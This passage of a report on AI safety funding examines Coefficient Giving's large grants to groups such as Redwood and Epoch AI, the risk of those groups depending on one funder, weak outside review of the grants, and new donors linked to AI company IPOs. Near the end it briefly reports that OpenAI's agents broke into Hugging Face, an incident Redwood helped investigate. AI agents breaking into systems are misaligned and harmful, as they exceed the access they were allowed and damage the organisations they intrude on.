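| No cap | $60 million | $100 million |
| 50 percent cap | $45 million | $135 million |

If only the next three years matter, the cap costs the group a quarter of its income and gives it nothing in return. Over ten years, it could be well worth having, provided there are other donors to find.

Coefficient Giving is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, and thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if it arrives much later. Its grantees could therefore still need money long after their current grants end.

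Its other reason is that much more philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to plan and hire, so money they get today is more useful than the same amount in two years. Coefficient Giving gave much the same reason for its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. If the new donors arrive, they will find larger organisations that can use their money well, and the dependence on one funder will have been temporary. If they don't, those organisations will have much bigger payrolls and still only one funder who can cover them. Coefficient Giving says it doesn't know how much money will come or when.

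Rapid growth also reduces how long a group's existing savings will last. Redwood had $6.5 million in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. If it spends $35 million a year, the same money will last about two months. A group growing this fast needs its reserves to grow along with its budget, and only its main funder is likely to pay for that.

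Another danger is that grantees will grow because their funder wants them to. Coefficient Giving is especially proud that its staff encouraged some grantees, including Redwood and Epoch AI, to propose bigger plans. In January 2026, Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million and thought it could make good use of another $10 million. Those sums plus the $5 million it spent in 2025 come to $18 million, less than the $22.7 million a year it now gets. Epoch AI's plans may simply have changed along with the field. But if even casual suggestions from staff could sway grantees, a direct request for bigger plans must be harder to resist.

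Fewer people now check these decisions too. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Grantees' boards aren't always very independent of the funder either. Two of Epoch AI's four directors in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, had worked at Coefficient Giving until the previous year. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board until 2023, and Cotra did until 2024. These directors were unlikely to see the work very differently from the funder, however good they were at the job.

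Paying for everything at the start seems right for Resolution and for whatever Tailwind produces, since the likely alternative is a much smaller organisation or none. The case is weaker for Epoch AI, which had already found other income. Reserves, outside reviews and early renewals would reduce the risk there without slowing the work. The funder promised Epoch AI three years of support, which is a good start. Redwood's two years offer less security for a group growing so fast.

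New donors could eventually restore some balance, but little of what they have committed so far is clearly meant for AI safety groups. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. These pledges could be worth an enormous amount, but they don't promise money to any particular organisation. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the company's own commitments include $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows in nonprofits. Money from AI companies and their staff would also be awkward for groups that examine those companies. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly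 so that it could warn people if it found only obstacles. The new donors also might not make funding much safer in a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI too, so a collapse in AI shares could hurt old and new donors at once.
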